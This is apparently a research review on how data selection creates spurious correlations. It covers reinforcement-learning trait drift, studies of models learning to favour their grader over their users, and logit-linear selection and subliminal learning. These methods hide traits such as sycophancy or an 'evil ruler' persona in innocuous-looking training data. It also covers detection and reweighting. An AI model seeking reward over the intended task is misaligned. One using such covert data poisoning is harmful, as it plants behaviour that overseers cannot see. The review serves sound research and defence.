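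In very small subsets, leaving out the hardest 3% of examples or including examples of medium difficulty sometimes helped, although both raised the bias level. Neither worked everywhere. With a 10% subset of Waterbirds, examples near the median difficulty gave a worst-group accuracy of 47.2%, compared with 68.5% for the most difficult examples. The filter that kept "ambiguous" SNLI examples also avoided the extremes of difficulty and reduced the number of telltale words, but that reduction alone would not show that a model had become more robust.

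On Waterbirds, selection worked best when it used knowledge of the backgrounds. About 240 pictures chosen at random within nearly equal groups gave a worst-group accuracy of 89.0%, compared with 58.2% for 1,900 pictures chosen at random without balancing. A larger balanced selection, with 40% of the data, gave 83.3%, probably because there were only 56 waterbirds on land, too few to keep the groups equal.

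Fazla and Hashemi try to get some of this benefit without knowing the spurious feature. They train one model to exaggerate the feature by giving more weight, after each pass, to the examples that are already easy for the model. They then train another model to predict what the first one can't, and give each example separate scores for its core and spurious parts. When they select 10% of Waterbirds this way, they report worst-group accuracy 11.33% higher than with standard training. The method assumes that whatever a network learns fastest is spurious, which would be wrong for a dataset where the easiest feature is the right one.

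### Keeping the outputs that earn a reward

Developers also train language models on text the models write themselves. The model produces several answers to a question, a program or reward model scores them, and the developers fine-tune the model on the best ones. Reinforcement learning uses the poor answers too. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a version in which the model writes 16 answers to each prompt. The training algorithm compares each answer's reward with the average of the other 15, then makes the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely.

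By the covariance identity, a trait that is uncorrelated with the reward should keep its frequency on average. In any one run, however, it can drift by chance. Suppose a model writes 64 answers, 32 of which contain a bulleted list, and the developers keep the 16 with the highest reward. If lists have nothing to do with the reward, the expected share of lists among the 16 is still a half, but its variance is

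(0.5 × 0.5 / 16) × (64 − 16) / (64 − 1) = 0.0119

This gives a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. The share will be below a third or above two thirds about 15% of the time.

If the model then starts to use lists exactly as often as the kept answers do, the next round begins from the new share and the deviations accumulate. Population geneticists know this process as genetic drift. For a starting share p and n kept answers per round, the variance after t rounds is

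p(1 − p) · [1 − (1 − 1/n)ᵗ]

With 16 kept answers per round, the standard deviation after ten rounds is 34 percentage points, so lists could easily have become universal or almost vanished. With 1,600, it is only 4 points. Rare traits are more likely to disappear by chance. If one answer in a thousand contains a pun, there is a 20% chance that 1,600 kept answers include none, and a model that learned perfectly from them would stop making puns.

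Common traits should therefore drift little by chance in large training runs. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes four weeks of reinforcement learning that produced more than 100 million outputs. But chance can still link a trait to particular questions. If developers keep 16 answers to each question, lists will be common in the kept answers to some questions and rare in the kept answers to others, and a model that memorises its training data could learn which questions go with lists.

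Small early differences can also grow if they affect the reward. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026), a small language model rated its own answers from 0 to 9, and the ratings served as the rewards. Zhong ran the training 60 times, with the same starting model and the same prompts in the same order. Some of the models claimed to have feelings, some professed loyalty to a political party, and some produced strings of hyphenated words. A model that began to favour some style could also begin to rate it more highly, so this is not a clean example of neutral drift.

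### Traits that nobody meant to reward

A trait that doesn't affect the reward can still spread if it is correlated with something that does. Suppose half of 64 answers contain lists, and a program rewards only correct answers. If 20 of the 32 answers with lists are correct, compared with 12 of the 32 without, then 62.5% of the correct answers contain lists. The odds of a list have risen by a factor of 5/3. If both accuracies stay the same, the odds rise by this factor in every round, and after five rounds 93% of the answers contain lists.

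Even a small difference in how often answers are kept compounds over rounds. If an answer with a list is 4% more likely to be kept than one without, the share of answers with lists rises from 50% to 69% in 20 rounds. Keeping more answers per round reduces random drift but not this growth, for the same reason that more data from a biased collector does not reduce the bias.

A feature can be linked with reward across a set of questions without being linked with it within any single question. Suppose a model writes 32 answers to an easy question, 24 of them with lists, and 32 to a hard question, 8 of them with lists. It gets 28 of the easy answers and 4 of the hard ones right, and lists make no difference to accuracy on either question. We would expect 22 of the 32 correct answers (69%) to have lists, compared with half of all answers, because most correct answers are to the easy question, where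 lists are more common. Comparing answers only with others to the same prompt, as in the method with 16 answers, removes this effect.

Rewards that come from human preferences often do respond to style. Suppose a reward model learned exactly the 65.5% preference for lists that Bharadwaj and colleagues measured, and developers repeatedly had a model write two answers and kept the one with the higher reward. If a share p of the answers have lists, the share among the kept ones is

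p² + 2p(1 − p) × 0.655

since a pair with two lists always yields a list, and a mixed pair yields one 65.5% of the time. Starting from 50%, this gives 58% after one round and 84% after five. A moderate preference in the data thus becomes a near-universal habit, even if every reader would be happy with a mixture. The habit could spread faster still if the reward model exaggerates the annotators' preference, as the earlier evidence on length suggests it may.

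The same reasoning applies to traits that disappear. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* describes a model for Indian languages that, before reinforcement learning, wrote in the correct script between 93.5% and 99.1% of the time in one set of tests. The report warns that a convention absent from every reward "can disappear quickly" even while the model gets better at reasoning. A convention independent of the reward would have no tendency to decline in a large run. But a reward that doesn't measure the script can still be correlated with it, for example if the model reasons more accurately in English.

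### Habits that work in many environments

Van der Weij and colleagues propose a framework for measuring such pressures, Trait Selection Decomposition, in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. The framework is meant to replace qualitative arguments about why a trait becomes more or less common during reinforcement learning with quantities that researchers can measure and compare. The team is mainly interested in misaligned traits, such as caring about whatever produces the reward instead of the task the developers intended. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, which are types of task with their own ways of assigning rewards.

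A small calculation shows how variety could have this effect. Suppose training has 20 rounds, split evenly between environments, and each round multiplies the odds of a successful habit by 1.5. With two environments, a trick that works in only one of them succeeds in 10 rounds, so its odds grow 58-fold. With ten environments, it succeeds in only two rounds, and its odds grow 2.25-fold. A habit that works everywhere, such as working out what the grader wants, succeeds in all 20 rounds in both cases, and its odds grow about 3,300-fold. If the odds of this general habit start at a thousandth of each trick's, they end up lower than the trick's with two environments but higher with ten.

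The blog post *Physics of RL* reaches the same hypothesis with an earlier toy model. In that model, enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominate, however rare it is at the start. Both the toy model and the calculation assume that what a trained model learns in one environment carries over to the others.

Experiments on reward-seeking have produced mixed results so far. In a July 2026 study, Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of a model from different stages of reinforcement learning and used artificial documents to teach each one that its grader favored one behavior and another authority, such as its users, favored a different one. Later versions chose the behavior the grader favored more often. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did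 not find the effect. This was a single course project, so it is limited evidence against the effect. Both results could also be correct, because pleasing the grader may earn extra reward in one developer's training environments but not in another's.

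## How can selected examples teach a language model something none of them mentions?

Selected examples can teach a language model something none of them mentions if each one slightly favors the same hidden trait, because small effects from thousands of examples add up during training. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to select such examples, called logit-linear selection, and applies it to an ordinary preference dataset. Some models trained on the selected examples answered in a foreign language, although all the examples were in English, and others kept bringing up an animal that no example mentioned.

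### Scoring preference pairs

Fine-tuning on preference pairs makes the chosen responses more probable relative to the rejected ones. A common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), compares the model in training with a frozen copy of the starting model, called the reference. For a prompt p, a chosen response r⁺ and a rejected response r⁻, define the margin

m = [log P(r⁺ | p) − log P(r⁻ | p)] − [log P_ref(r⁺ | p) − log P_ref(r⁻ | p)]

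The margin m starts at zero and grows as training raises the probability of the chosen response relative to that of the rejected one. DPO minimises −log σ(βm), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). A larger β keeps the model closer to the reference model.

Logit-linear selection scores every pair before any training. It needs a selector model, whose probabilities we can call Q, and a system prompt s, which is a standing instruction such as "always answer in Spanish". The score is

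w = [log Q(r⁺ | p, s) − log Q(r⁻ | p, s)] − [log Q(r⁺ | p) − log Q(r⁻ | p)]

Suppose that without the system prompt, the chosen response has a log-probability of −40 and the other has −42, so the chosen one is e², or about 7.4, times as probable. Both are in English. The system prompt, an instruction to answer in Spanish, makes both much less probable, at −55 and −57.3. But the chosen one is now e^2.3, or about 10, times as probable as the other, so the score is 2.3 − 2 = 0.3. The score is positive because the instruction made the chosen response more probable relative to the other, even though neither contains any Spanish.

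According to Stanford's *Subliminal Effects* (2026), a set of seminar slides on this research, the method also divides each score by the response's length and discards negative scores. It then keeps a fixed share of the highest-scoring pairs, and a second model trains on them without the system prompt.

The score w has the same form as the DPO margin. If the selector is also the reference model, w is the margin the model would have with the system prompt and no training. The selected pairs are therefore the ones on which the system prompt would produce the largest margins. The system prompt is absent during training, so the model's weights have to change to raise those margins, and one change that raises all of them is to respond as if the prompt were there.

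### The assumption behind the method

There are usually many other ways to raise the margins, such as memorising the chosen responses. To explain why training should favor the hidden trait, Aden-Ali and colleagues assume that log-probabilities have a simple structure:

log P(r | p, s) ≈ φ(s) · ψ(p, r)

Here φ(s) is a list of numbers that depends only on the system prompt, and ψ(p, r) is a list of the same length that depends only on the prompt and response. The dot stands for the inner product, which multiplies matching entries and adds the results. In lecture notes also titled *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, Syla and Li (2026) put the length of the lists at about 10,000, which is tiny compared with the number of possible texts. They cite earlier measurements by Golowich and colleagues, who found that such approximations work for a range of modern language models, and that untrained models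 lack this structure but develop it during pretraining.

If we put this into the score and write ∅ for an empty system prompt, we get

w ≈ [φ(s) − φ(∅)] · [ψ(p, r⁺) − ψ(p, r⁻)]

The first bracket is the trait direction, meaning the direction in which the system prompt shifts the model. The second bracket represents the preference pair as an arrow in the same space. The score measures how far that arrow points along the trait direction.

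Syla and Li also assume that fine-tuning hardly changes ψ and mostly moves φ(∅), the model's default position. Training on many pairs then moves the default position roughly along the sum of their arrows. If that sum points along the trait direction, the model starts to respond without a system prompt as it would with one.

*Subliminal Effects in Your Data and the Theory Behind Them* (Shetty, 2026) states an informal theorem. Roughly, if the approximation holds and the selector is close to the reference model, any model that nearly minimises the DPO loss on the selected pairs has margins that correlate positively with those of the prompted reference model. The theorem does not cover a selector and a student from different families, so for that case the paper also assumes that ψ is nearly the same in different language models.

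We need these assumptions only to explain why training on high-scoring examples has the effect it does. A program can calculate the scores without them by reading the four log-probabilities directly from the selector. It is hard to know how accurate the approximation must be. Each score is a small difference between much larger log-probabilities, so an approximation could fit the log-probabilities well overall and still get many of the scores wrong.

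### Ten thousand weak correlations

Aden-Ali and colleagues point out that most examples are unrelated in meaning to any given trait but still correlate slightly with it, positively or negatively. A simplified calculation shows how selection can turn these small correlations into a strong effect.

Suppose each of 100,000 pairs is an arrow of length 1 that points in a random direction in a space of 10,000 dimensions. An arrow's component along the trait direction typically has a size of about 1/√10,000, or 0.01, and is as often negative as positive. The components roughly follow a normal distribution, so the average among the top tenth is 1.755 times that size, or about 0.0176.

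| | 10,000 random pairs | 10,000 highest-scoring pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average component along the trait direction | About 0 | 0.0176 |
| Sum along the trait direction | About 1, of either sign | 176 |
| Length of the sum in all other directions | 100 | 100 |
| Angle between the sum and the trait direction | About 90° | 30° |

A typical selected pair is at an angle of 89° to the trait direction, so it would look unrelated to the trait. But the pairs' components along the trait direction all have the same sign, so their sum grows in proportion to the number of pairs. The components in other directions mostly cancel, so their sum grows only with the square root of that number. With 1,000 selected pairs instead of 10,000, the angle between the sum of the pairs and the trait direction would be 61°, and with 100,000 it would be 10°.

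People collect real pairs to teach something, so the pairs' directions aren't random. Suppose every pair also has a component of 0.1 towards being a helpful assistant. The 10,000 selected pairs then add up to 1,000 in that direction and still 176 in the trait direction, so the model would mainly learn to be helpful but also pick up the trait. Aden-Ali and colleagues give this kind of shared direction as a reason to select from preference pairs instead of single responses. The differences between chosen and rejected responses are more varied than single responses, which tend to point towards the same intended behavior and can make selection less effective.

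### Is the hidden trait a label-independent pattern?

To compare this with the watermark example, we can put the two responses of each pair in random order. The label is the response people chose, and the feature is the response whose log-probability rises more, or falls less, when we add the system prompt. The score w is positive when these are the same response.

If half of the scores in the full dataset are positive, the feature is independent of the label, and the trait produces a label-independent pattern in the data. Keeping only high scores then has the same effect as keeping only the tosses where two coins match. The feature agrees with the label in every remaining pair and provides one bit of information about it, even though selection hasn't changed any response or label.

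This feature is harder to notice than a watermark. A program can compute it only by running a language model on each response, and it may not correspond to anything obvious in the text. Pairs can also favor the trait for different reasons, such as a word choice in one and a turn of phrase in another.

Whether half of the scores are positive depends on the trait. People who judge chatbot responses have no obvious reason to choose the ones that a fondness for owls makes more probable. But in some preference datasets, responses that agree more with the user are already chosen more often, so scores for a prompt that asks for flattery could be mostly positive before selection. Selection would then strengthen an existing correlation instead of creating one.

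### Animals, languages and an evil ruler

Aden-Ali and colleagues tested their method on Tulu 2.5, a standard preference dataset for training helpful assistants. According to Shetty, the selector was the open model OLMo2-7B-Instruct. The researchers kept the highest-scoring tenth of the pairs and removed examples directly related to the trait.

| Trait | System prompt used for scoring | Filter | Test after training |
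| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fondness for an animal | Love this animal and bring it up in everything you write | No mention of the animal | Share of answers that mention the animal |
| Language | Answer every prompt in this language | English examples only | Share of answers in the language |
| Persona | You are an evil ruler who wants to subordinate humanity | Directly related examples | Number of answers that a language model judges to be misaligned |

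The test for the first two traits used 100 answers to each of ten general-knowledge questions. The trained models showed all three kinds of trait without a system prompt. In one example, a model asked about personal budgeting warned about the "elephant in the bushes", meaning large unexpected bills.

The language result is the strongest evidence that the examples did not simply demonstrate the behavior, because a model cannot copy Spanish sentences from English text. The persona result is less clear, because a response can be harsh or domineering without being directly about despots. A filter could therefore leave in many examples that display the attitude.

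Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) repeated this kind of experiment with a random control in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*. They used a smaller selector, OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, and kept about 3% of the pairs from Tulu 2.5 (25,000 of 740,000). They selected one subset to favor sycophancy and another to favor an AI that wants to harm people. Training on either subset strengthened the corresponding trait compared with both the starting model and a model trained on random pairs. The random control matters because preference training on any pairs might have made the models more agreeable.

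The effect also occurs with datasets other than Tulu. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) applied the method to four other preference datasets with the system prompt "You really love owls." Depending on the dataset's size, they kept anywhere from the top 5% of the positively scored pairs to all of them. They also tested pairs in which the model itself wrote the chosen response with the owl prompt and the rejected response without it. Even among these, the high-scoring pairs transferred the trait more strongly than a random set of the same size.

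### Number sequences from a model told to love owls

In the best-known experiment of this kind, Cloud and colleagues (2025; *Nature*, 2026) generated the data with a model instead of selecting it from an existing collection. They told a "teacher" model in its system prompt that it loves owls, then asked it to continue lists of numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything other than numbers in the requested format. They then fine-tuned a "student", initially the same model but without the system prompt, on the remaining sequences. When asked for its favorite animal, the student named owls much more often than before fine-tuning. The researchers called this effect subliminal learning.

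The log-linear account treats it as another case of the same mechanism. A response sampled from the prompted teacher is, on average, more probable with the system prompt than without it. We can state this exactly, because the average of

log P(r | p, s) − log P(r | p)

over the teacher's responses is a relative entropy, so it can't be negative. Hu and colleagues' results give an idea of the size. They generated number sequences with prompts about four animals, and measured the average loss, or negative log-probability, on sequences they had held out. It was 0.516 with the model's default system prompt and 0.410 with the prompt that had generated the data. So the numbers do contain information about the prompt, although a reader would not see it.

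We can also describe the teacher's output as selected data. Sampling with the system prompt gives the same distribution as sampling without it and keeping each response with a probability proportional to P(r | p, s) / P(r | p). Similarly, a program that never generates watermarked cats produces the same distribution as a person who throws them away. In practice, subliminal learning needs a teacher that writes new data, while logit-linear selection works on responses that other people and models wrote for unrelated purposes.

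Researchers disagree about where in the sequences the information lies. *It's Owl in the Numbers* (Zur and colleagues, 2025) proposes that some tokens, the units of text a model processes, are entangled, so raising the probability of "owl" also raises the probability of certain numbers. A commenter on the post objected that shuffling the numbers within each response had drastically weakened the transfer in Cloud and colleagues' experiments, which suggests that the order of the numbers matters. Feng and colleagues report that other researchers trace the effect to rare positions where teachers with different traits would have continued the sequence differently. This explanation is compatible with the log-linear account, because the log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, and a few tokens may contribute most of the difference.

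### When the trait does not transfer

If ψ were nearly the same in all language models, data from one model should affect others in the same way. Data chosen by logit-linear selection often does. The abstract of *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* reports that a selected subset keeps its effect across models with different architectures. The Stanford slides list results from other student models for animals and misalignment, but only from OLMo2-7B for language. Hu and colleagues trained Llama, Qwen and Rnj-1 models, as well as a newer OLMo, on the subsets selected using OLMo-2-1B.

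Transfer between model families mostly fails with number sequences. In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, numbers generated by GPT-4.1 nano transmitted the trait to another copy of GPT-4.1 nano but not to Qwen2.5. The trait did transfer between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, probably because they were trained from the same checkpoint, according to a summary on Anthropic's alignment blog. The summary concludes that the datasets contain "model-specific patterns" instead of generally meaningful content. Feng and colleagues found weak transfer between different base models.

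This is a problem for the assumption that ψ is universal, at least if ψ is meant to cover every kind of text. Models may represent ordinary sentences in similar ways because they learned from similar text, but there is much less reason to expect this for arbitrary lists of numbers.

Ordinary text may also transfer traits because traces of their meaning remain in it. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* reports that normal-looking text can transfer positive sentiment about Catholicism or New York City from one model family to another. In a similar experiment, called phantom transfer, a teacher model with such a preference answers ordinary instructions, and filters remove every answer that seems to refer to the subject it favors. Feng and colleagues describe follow-up work in which people and language models could still often identify the preference by reading the filtered data. Two groups attribute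 the transfer between model families to these traces.

The same could be true of some logit-linear subsets. Removing every example that contains the word "elephant" does not remove answers about savannas or ivory. If selection favors those answers, a model from any family could learn the association in the usual way, and a universal ψ would not be needed to explain it. The English-only subsets are harder to explain this way, but the slides show no transfer to another model for those subsets.

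A student may fail to learn a trait even when the training data contain information about it. Hu and colleagues had two Llama 3 models generate number sequences with an animal prompt, then trained each model on its own sequences. The usual training method hardly changed the models' preferences. But the models did acquire the trait when the researchers added 16 random tokens or emojis to the system prompt during training and testing, or when they trained only the embedding matrix, the table that converts tokens into lists of numbers. The researchers also used a method for recovering hidden prompts to confirm that the animal could be identified from the datasets.

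### Adapters, penalties and the amount of data

Whether a model learns the trait can depend on how it is fine-tuned. Many developers use low-rank adaptation, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small added adapter. The adapter's rank is the number of independent directions in which it can change each weight matrix. Feng and colleagues trained a student on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher told to love cats. The student named the cat as its favorite animal 87% of the time when trained with a rank-1 adapter, but only 3% of the time with full fine-tuning, which can change every weight freely.

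An earlier study had found the strongest transfer at medium adapter ranks and concluded that subliminal learning was an artifact of the adapters. Feng and colleagues traced this pattern to using one learning rate for every rank. When they chose the best learning rate for each rank, transfer fell steadily as the rank rose. With 500,000 sequences, transfer was strong at every rank and with full fine-tuning, so subliminal learning does not require adapters.

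With logit-linear selection, low-rank adapters also transferred the trait more strongly than full fine-tuning wherever the trait transferred. But rank mattered less than it did with number sequences, and for some datasets it made hardly any difference.

The calculation with random arrows fits one of these results well. In that calculation, adding new examples makes the sum grow faster along the trait direction than in other directions, but repeating the same examples scales the whole sum and leaves its angle to the trait direction unchanged. When Feng and colleagues trained students for 40 passes over 10,000 number sequences, the students' preference for cats kept rising slowly, but at the higher ranks it stayed below the level produced by two passes over 25,800 distinct sequences.

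The calculation does not explain why low ranks need so much less data. Feng and colleagues suggest that the hidden traits are simple changes to the model, and that regularisation favours simple changes over memorising individual examples. Penalising the size of the weight changes also strengthened the transfer of number-sequence traits to high-rank adapters, which supports this explanation. Similarly, in the earlier regression example, a penalty moved some of the weight from the core feature to the spurious one.

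The effect of β fits the log-linear account less well. Shetty explains that as β approaches zero, the DPO objective approaches a plain difference of log-probabilities, which is the case he mostly considers. The account, in which the effects of the examples simply add up, should therefore be most accurate for small β. But when Feng and colleagues trained on 15,000 selected pairs from the SHP dataset, students with a β of 0.02 barely acquired the trait, and raising β from 0.04 to 0.16 strengthened it. A small β also lets the model move further from its starting point, where the assumption that ψ stays fixed may no longer hold. The direction of the summed data alone does not determine what a model learns from it.

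Whether a trait appears to have transferred also depends on how researchers measure it. Feng and colleagues found that many students, when asked for a favorite animal in one word, answered "Qwen", the name of the model itself, but still mentioned the hidden animal in replies to everyday questions. A study that used only the one-word question could miss a trait that had transferred.

### Do weak effects really add up?

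Prompts provide more direct evidence that these effects add, because researchers can vary one detail at a time without training anything. In *Model Hypnosis*, Boix-Adsera and Tessler (2026) gave models a list of ten animals and asked whether they preferred the number 5 or 7. They fitted a formula in which each animal in each position adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of the answer. They used it to find one list that made Qwen2.5-14B answer 7 with 99.3% probability and another that made it answer 5 with the same probability.

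Repeats of the test used other questions and other irrelevant details, such as typing errors and paraphrases, on 16 models. The additive formula explained a median of about 75% of the variation between new random prompts, with individual cases ranging from roughly 30% to 99%. Prompts optimised for one model also tended to push other models in the same direction.

These experiments show that many irrelevant details have small, consistent effects on a model's answers, and that adding those effects together approximates their combined effect well in most cases but poorly in some. The experiments left the models' weights unchanged, so they don't show that effects add up in the same way during fine-tuning.

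## Can a correlation made by selection be detected and undone?

If we know the source distribution or the selection rule, we can measure a correlation that selection created and usually undo it. This is harder when we know less. If we know only which examples have the attribute we suspect is spurious, we have to assume how that attribute was related to the label before selection. If nobody has identified a suspicious pattern, we first have to find one.

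### When we know the source or the rule

Suppose again that somebody rejects 60% of the watermarked dogs from the thousand photographs. The odds ratio between watermark and dog is 1 in the source and 0.4 among the 850 that remain. To check that this isn't chance, we take the natural logarithm of 0.4, which is −0.92, and compare it with its standard error:

√(1/100 + 1/250 + 1/250 + 1/250) = 0.15

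The difference is about six standard errors. The comparison has to be with the whole source rather than the rejects, because the kept and rejected photographs in the picture editor's collection had the same odds ratio.

To undo the selection, we weight each remaining example by one over its chance of being kept. Statisticians call this inverse-probability weighting.

| | Source | Chance of being kept | Kept | Weight | Weighted count |
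| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Watermarked dogs | 250 | 0.4 | 100 | 2.5 | 250 |
| Watermarked cats | 250 | 1 | 250 | 1 | 250 |
| Unmarked dogs | 250 | 1 | 250 | 1 | 250 |
| Unmarked cats | 250 | 1 | 250 | 1 | 250 |

Selection multiplied the share of each group by s, its chance of being kept, and the weight 1/s cancels this. The same holds for the average of any quantity t, such as a model's error:

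E[t] = P(S = 1) · E[t / s | S = 1]

A model trained on the weighted photographs therefore minimises, on average, the same error as one trained on the full thousand. We need to know the rule only up to a constant factor, because doubling every weight doesn't change which model has the lowest error.

The weights must reflect everything the selection depended on. The automatic check that discarded pictures with a covered muzzle also left 100 watermarked dogs, but 50 had long muzzles and 50 had short ones, compared with 200 and 50 in the source. The correct weights are therefore 4 for the long-muzzled dogs and 1 for the short-muzzled ones. If we instead give all 100 a weight of 2.5, the watermark and the label become independent again, but the weighted data contain 125 watermarked dogs of each kind. Among short-muzzled animals, 33% of the watermarked ones are now dogs, compared with 17% of the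 unmarked ones. Both figures were 17% before the weighting, so the wrong weights have made the watermark useful to a model that already measures muzzles.

### Empty and nearly empty groups

Weighting fails if selection removes all 250 watermarked dogs, because there are none left to weight. If muzzles identify the animals perfectly, the rule "go by the muzzle" is right for all 750 remaining pictures. The rule "say cat if there is a watermark, and otherwise go by the muzzle" is also right for all of them, so both rules fit the data equally well. We could train on the 500 unmarked pictures alone, but they would not determine how the model treats a watermark.

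In *DISCO*, Kavak, Wolf and Wachinger (2026) assume that every value of the suspected attribute occurs with every label, however rarely. They conclude that if the label completely determines the attribute, debiasing is generally impossible "without further guidance", whatever the method.

A nearly empty group is usable but expensive. Suppose somebody keeps only 2% of the watermarked dogs. About five remain, each with a weight of 50, so one odd picture counts as 50 odd pictures. A common measure of the cost is the effective sample size, which is the number of equally weighted examples that would give about the same precision:

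(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

The effective sample size is 727 for the 850 photographs, but only 75 for the 755 that remain after the harsher selection. The number of watermarked dogs that survive selection is also random. If each has a 2% chance of being kept, their weighted count has a standard deviation of 111 around its average of 250, compared with 19 when the chance is 40%. Capping the weights at 10 would reduce this noise, but the five surviving dogs would count as 50 instead of 250, which leaves an odds ratio of 0.2.

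### Balancing by group

Often the discarded examples are gone and the selection rule was never written down, but the attribute was recorded. We can then balance the groups, meaning the combinations of label and attribute. For the 850 photographs, a weight of 2.125 for each watermarked dog and 0.85 for every other photograph gives each group a total weight of 212.5. We can also take 100 photographs from each group, which avoids large weights but discards 450 photographs.

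Balancing assumes that attribute and label were independent in the source, instead of relying on knowledge of the source. That assumption is correct for the watermark. For the agency that mostly photographs dogs, balancing would remove a correlation that existed before selection, and whether we want that depends on where the model will be used.

Schwartz and Stanovsky prove that balancing every combination of words leaves nothing to learn, but this does not rule out balancing a single watermark. However, Joshi and colleagues point to another of Schwartz and Stanovsky's arguments, that balancing the labels for even one feature can skew them for others. In the automatic check example, 17% of short-muzzled animals were dogs both in the source and after the check, and balancing the watermark raises this to 26%.

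Schwartz and Stanovsky describe models finding new shortcuts as fast as people balance datasets, and they suggest reconsidering whether to build large training sets at all. That conclusion seems too strong for features like the watermark, which we can identify and which have no bearing on the answer.

It is more persuasive for language, where many suspected features are also necessary. Joshi and colleagues found that balancing made accuracy similar with and without added exclamation marks, but not with high and low word overlap. They also scored how easily a simple classifier could recover each feature from a model's internal representation, with higher scores meaning easier recovery. After balancing, the score fell from 47.6 to 10.2 for the exclamation marks and went from 3.5 to 3.6 for word overlap.

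Their explanation is that a model needs word overlap in combination with other features, just as it needs "not" to interpret "not good", so it still represents the feature after the correlation is removed. They also trained networks on artificial strings in which one symbol reversed the label, and the networks represented that symbol even when it was independent of the label. Finding a necessary feature inside a model is therefore not evidence that balancing failed.

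Balancing can still help with these features because it gives more weight to rare constructions such as double negation. But the model then has to learn those constructions, which Joshi and colleagues suggest takes more examples or a larger model.

### Which independence should a model satisfy?

Instead of changing the data, we can penalise a model during training when its output depends on the recorded attribute. The conditions that Veitch and colleagues derived for invariant predictors determine which kind of dependence to penalise:

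| Direction of cause and effect | Source of the spurious link | The output must be independent of the attribute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The label affects the input | Confounding or selection | Among examples with the same label |
| The input affects the label | Confounding only | Overall |
| The input affects the label | Selection only, with a purely spurious association | Among examples with the same label |

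Identifying the animal in a photograph belongs in the first row, because the animal determines the pixels. Predicting whether readers will find a review helpful belongs in one of the other rows, because readers base that judgment on the text.

The wrong penalty can make a model rely more on the attribute. In the 600 photographs, a perfect muzzle detector labels watermarked pictures "dog" more often than unmarked ones, so a penalty on overall dependence counts against it. A model that ignores watermarks can equalise the two rates only by labelling dogs and cats "dog" equally often, which makes it right half the time. A model that uses the watermark could label 150 of the watermarked dogs "dog" and every other watermarked picture "cat", then label all 50 unmarked dogs and 100 of the unmarked cats "dog". It would then label half of the watermarked pictures and half of the unmarked ones "dog",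 and be right for 400 of the 600, about 17 percentage points better than the model that ignores watermarks.

The other mismatch is harmful for a different reason. Suppose product type affects both a review's sentiment and how generously readers vote, while the review's topic also affects helpfulness. Helpfulness is then a collider. If readers vote less generously on reviews of clothes, the clothes reviews they do mark as helpful are more likely to have a useful topic. Because product type also affects sentiment, topic and sentiment are correlated among reviews with the same label. A penalty on that correlation would penalize a predictor that uses only the topic, even though that predictor is invariant.

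Veitch and colleagues tested both penalties by fine-tuning BERT, a 2018 language model. In the experiment with suffixes on "the" and "and", the label affects the text, so the correct penalty applies within each label. With that penalty, swapping the suffixes changed 1.4% of the predicted labels. The best result with the overall penalty was 2.8%, and a penalty strong enough to make the model insensitive to the suffixes greatly reduced its accuracy.

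In another test, the model predicted from a review whether a product had the tag "Clothing", and sentiment was the attribute to ignore. The overall penalty made the model more sensitive to swapped adjectives than no penalty did, as expected from the calculation above. On MultiNLI, with negation as the attribute, the penalty within labels greatly improved worst-group accuracy, but the overall penalty did not help. When the penalty was too strong, the model gave the same answer for every input, which satisfies any independence condition.

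Veitch and colleagues prove that the correct condition also helps when the selection rule changes. In the first and third rows of the table, the invariant predictor with the lowest training error also has the lowest error among invariant predictors under any other selection rule that leaves the shares of the labels unchanged. The second row requires a further assumption about how the confounder affects the label. If the association is also purely spurious and every attribute value occurs with more than one label, no other predictor has a lower worst-case error.

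Kavak and colleagues arrive at the same condition in a different way. They show that when the label affects the input, independence given the label removes the influence of every recorded attribute, whether the link came from a confounder, from selection or from an unwanted intermediate step. It is therefore unnecessary to know whether a watermark came from an agency or a careless collector. The proof doesn't cover unrecorded attributes, which can still influence the model.

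### Searching for unknown shortcuts

*UNMASK* describes an automated search for attributes that nobody has named. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short piece of code that is true or false for any text. The program then works through four steps:

1. It tests each pattern's association with each label on part of the data, corrects for the number of tests, and repeats the test on the rest.
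2. It looks at examples that have the pattern but a different label, and checks whether the trained classifier still predicts the associated label too often.
3. It has a language model edit examples to remove the pattern without changing the correct label, and measures how far the classifier's probability falls.
4. It uses the patterns that pass to form groups for balancing.

On MultiNLI, the search produced ten patterns, including word overlap and negation. The edits confirmed that BERT relied on nine of them and RoBERTa, a later model, on six. Neither model relied on the pattern with "always" or "every" in the first sentence and "never" or "no" in the second, even though it was strongly correlated with contradiction (an odds ratio of 10).

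In a set of online comments labeled as toxic or neutral, six of the ten patterns were mentions of social groups. They covered all of the eight groups that human annotators had marked except "male" and "female". Balancing the data by the patterns and retraining BERT's last layer raised worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8%. An earlier study that used the annotators' groups had reached 70.1%. Patterns based on single words that had passed the same statistical tests gave 68.2%.

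The results depended heavily on which method used the patterns. One method trains a small model on the suspected patterns alone, so that the main model is less likely to learn them. This method gave 66.0% with *UNMASK*'s patterns and 69.3% with a plain list of the ten most predictive words.

Weighting combinations of pattern and label by the inverse of their frequency, so that rare ones count more, added little to that method. BERT's accuracy on HANS, the test set of misleading sentence pairs, was 52.4% after ordinary training, 63.8% with the method, and 65.0% with both the method and the weights. The 1.2-point gain from the weights is well within the variation between training runs, which had a standard deviation of more than 4 points. On the comments, the weights lowered worst-group accuracy by 1.3 points for BERT and 3.1 for RoBERTa.

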